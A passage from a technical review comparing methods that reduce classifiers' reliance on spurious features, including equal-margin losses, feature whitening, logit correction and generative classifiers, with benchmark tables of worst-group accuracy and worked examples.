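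The $\sigma$-stitch loss mirrors the logistic loss beyond a threshold. The other two losses add a penalty on the size of the output $h(x)$, either $\lambda \ln(1 + h(x)^2)$ or $\lambda\,h(x)^2$. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed the latter, called spectral decoupling, in 2021 for a different reason. In the simulation with 300 dimensions, linear classifiers trained with these losses reached 100% test accuracy or close to it within 5,000 passes, while ordinary training stayed below 40%.

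Encouraging equal margins can also help when a few unusual points cause the geometric skew. The simplest loss that does this is $(1 - m)^2$. On the hundred photographs with two animals at odd angles, it gives weights of 0.99 on shape and 0.02 on the ground, compared with 1.33 and 0.33 for the max-margin classifier. It leaves the two odd photographs with a margin of about 0.5 instead of using the ground to raise it. But if every majority point is at distance 0.2 and every minority point at distance 1, the max-margin weights of 1.67 and 0.67 already give every point a margin of exactly 1, so equalizing the margins changes nothing.

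Puli and colleagues compared their losses with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network, gives the points it misclassifies a larger weight, and trains a second network. They tuned every method twice, first using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and then using only average accuracy over the classes. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy with the first kind of tuning, then the second:

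| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8%, 57.5% | 70.8%, 69.1% | 60.1%, 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2%, 53.3% | 71.7%, 71.7% | 69.9%, 53.4% |
| $\sigma$-damped loss | 79.4%, 70.8% | 78.6%, 74.8% | 69.6%, 65.6% |
| $\sigma$-stitch loss | 81.1%, 76.7% | 75.9%, 74.5% | 67.8%, 66.0% |
| Logarithmic output penalty | 82.8%, 74.2% | 78.2%, 77.9% | 68.4%, 66.8% |
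| Spectral decoupling | 81.4%, 70.3% | 80.5%, 78.7% | 69.9%, 67.8% |

The second figures matter most to someone without any group labels. Just Train Twice does not need group labels for training, but without them for tuning it did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. The equal-margin losses beat ordinary training by about 5 to 19 points. These figures are averages over only two runs. The theorem does not explain the gains, because the networks have more parameters than training points. The losses also needed different settings for each class, because the classes are unequal in size.

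The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that an invariant feature determines the label. Average validation accuracy is then a reasonable guide, because only a classifier that uses this feature can also get the rare groups right. If the invariant feature is noisy, the classifier with the highest validation accuracy may rely on the spurious feature.

The same experiments complicate the advice about step size and weight decay. On CelebA, changing these two settings changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points, and a large step size with strong weight decay gave the best result. Puli and colleagues think that the resulting instability kept the network from maximising its margins. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. This explanation is tentative because it rests on the loss curves of two runs. If it is right, large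 steps helped this network by keeping it away from the max-margin solution, whereas in the four-point task they help by bringing the classifier closer to it.

### Whitening the features

Holstege and colleagues changed the features instead of the loss. In their rewritten max-margin problem, the squared norm of the weights is

$$\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along their $k$-th principal direction and $v_k$ is the typical size of that direction's contribution to the output. For the same contribution, a direction with variance 100 costs a hundredth as much as a direction with variance 1. This difference in cost is why the max-margin classifier favours high-variance directions. Weight decay adds the same sum to the loss, so it has the same preference at any strength.

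On whitened data, where the variance in every direction is 1, the max-margin classifier minimises the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1. This discourages margins larger than necessary, much as the losses of Puli and colleagues do. For a linear classifier on centred data, spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening followed by weight decay.

For noisy features and more noise coordinates than training points, the theorem of Holstege and colleagues gives the weights that the classifier approaches as the sample grows:

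$$w_{\mathrm{inv}} \to \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} \to \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 2p-1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, measured before the spurious one is scaled up by $B$. The size of the spurious feature no longer affects its contribution. For $p = 0.9$, the limits are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Invariant weight $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | Spurious contribution $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ |
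|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

These are the weights that least-squares regression would give the two features with unlimited data. The classifier therefore still uses the spurious feature to the extent that it adds information about the label.

Whitening causes problems when the number of dimensions is close to the number of training points. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening inflates them until the classifier can use them to fit individual points. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formulas imply that the noise typically adds $\sqrt{0.0097/(\psi - 1)}$ to the output on a new point, where $\psi$ is the number of noise coordinates per training point. This is 0.10 at $\psi = 2$ but 0.99 at $\psi = 1.01$, which is as large as the invariant feature's contribution and would reduce accuracy to about 83%. Holstege and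 colleagues reduce this problem with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the sample variances before whitening.

Whitening the last-layer features of fine-tuned networks raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over scaling each feature to unit variance. It also gave a significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Class-balanced validation accuracy determined the strength of the penalty, so neither training nor tuning used group labels. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining on a balanced subset improved the results only on Waterbirds.

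Whitening depends on the spurious feature being among the high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI, and acknowledge that whitening does not remove other causes of reliance on spurious features. A few unusual points near the boundary are one such cause. On the hundred photographs with two odd angles, whitening leaves the max-margin weights unchanged, because the odd photographs must still reach a margin of 1.

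### Logit correction

Another approach estimates the missing group labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, train two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that emphasises examples already easy for it to classify, which makes it rely on the spurious feature. The method uses this network's prediction as a proxy for that feature, so if the network labels a photograph "camel", the method treats the background as sand. The method then uses a running average over batches to estimate how common each combination of label and background is.

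The second network uses these estimates to adjust its class scores, or logits. With two classes, its loss on a point with margin $m$ is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-m+\iota}\right), \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{\text{share with the other label and the same background}}{\text{share with this label and the same background}}.$$

In the hundred photographs, $\iota = \ln(0.45/0.05) = 2.2$ for a cow on sand and −2.2 for a cow on grass. At the start of training, each minority photograph pulls with strength 0.9 and each majority photograph with strength 0.1. The 10 minority photographs have a total pull of 9, as do the 90 majority photographs, so the correction removes the statistical skew exactly.

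Later it overcorrects, because once the margins are large, the minority's total weight in the loss is nine times the majority's. On the four points, the spurious weight would drift towards −1.10, although its size relative to the invariant weight would shrink as training continued.

Liu and colleagues also claim to reduce the geometric skew, because the loss requires a larger margin on minority points. This conflicts with Behnia and colleagues' analysis for linear classifiers on separable data, where the additive term $\iota$ does not change the limit. As evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the trained networks had much larger margins on the minority than on the majority, but an additive term produces such a difference at any finite time, even if the limit stays the same.

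The method's second part, Group MixUp, replaces each estimated minority image with a blend of that image and a majority image of the same class, giving the minority image a weight between 0.5 and 1. This adds variety to the minority, but it cannot increase the norm needed to separate the data with a linear classifier on fixed features. The margin of a blend is the weighted average of the two original margins, with the same weights, so it is at least 1 whenever both of those are. Any effect on the geometric skew would have to come from how the network learns its features.

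The results are good despite these objections. The reported worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, compared with 85.8% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately and together on a dataset of faces, where age is the label and gender is the spurious feature. Minority accuracy was 56.9% with ordinary training, 63.2% with Group MixUp, 66.5% with logit correction and 69.7% with both.

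They also trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, on CIFAR10 images where a type of visual corruption was the spurious feature. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 20.8% with ordinary training, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with logit correction. Logit correction therefore did better than reweighting on fixed features, but this could be because it corrected the statistical skew better.

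Instead of using group labels, the method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one, so that the first network's mistakes identify the minority. Mislabelled images would also look like minority examples. Liu and colleagues mark their main comparisons as using no group labels in training. For two further experiments on coloured digits, their tables list group labels as available for validation, so the method's results may depend partly on tuning with those labels.

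### Generative classifiers

The methods described so far learn to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier instead learns how likely each input is within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, and chooses the class that maximises $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from current image and text generators.

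The image classifier is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from an image given its class. To classify a photograph, noise is added to it many times, and the model predicts that noise under each class label. The predicted class is the one with the smallest average error. The text classifier is a language model trained on passages that each start with a class marker. The predicted class is the one whose marker gives the passage the highest probability.

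A network that predicts labels can stop learning from a majority example once the spurious feature gives that example a large margin, but a generative model must still account for the rest of the input. Li and colleagues measured the gradients on individual comments in CivilComments. They found that the ordinary classifier's gradients soon vanished on the majority group, while the generative classifier's stayed about equal on the two groups and grew slightly.

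They tuned all methods on class-balanced accuracy in the training distribution, without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images from later years than the training data. The middle column gives the best of three other methods that also used no group labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative classifier |
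|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The large gain on Waterbirds is partly due to a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, and an ordinary network trained on only 4,795 images classifies birds poorly. Pretrained networks do much better on this dataset even without a remedy. On CivilComments, the gain came with a drop in average accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%.

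Model size does not seem to explain the results. The image generator had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, a label-predicting model with the same architecture and size as the generative one reached 35.7% on its worst group.

In a linear example, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a Gaussian and assumes that both classes have the same covariance. Their data had a slightly noisy invariant feature, a two-valued spurious feature with $p = 0.9$ and 1,024 noise coordinates. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training points, while logistic regression relied on that feature until there were thousands of training points.

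This advantage depends on a precise invariant feature. With unlimited data, LDA gives the spurious feature a contribution of

$$\frac{B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}}{w_{\mathrm{inv}}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the invariant feature within a class. The ratio is 0.05 at $\sigma = 0.15$, the value in their main experiment, and 0.80 at $\sigma = 0.6$. When they raised $\sigma$ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority test points. Whitening has the same weakness, because the limits in the theorem of Holstege and colleagues have the same ratio that LDA would give on their data.

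A generative classifier replaces group labels with the assumption that, relative to the distance between the classes, the invariant feature varies less within each class than the spurious one does. Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers do best when the inputs contain a lot of irrelevant noise, and that logistic regression does better when there is little. They also consider diffusion models too computationally demanding to be practical for classifying images, since each image takes many passes through the network for every class. LDA on a pretrained network's features would need little computation, but their evidence for LDA comes from synthetic data.
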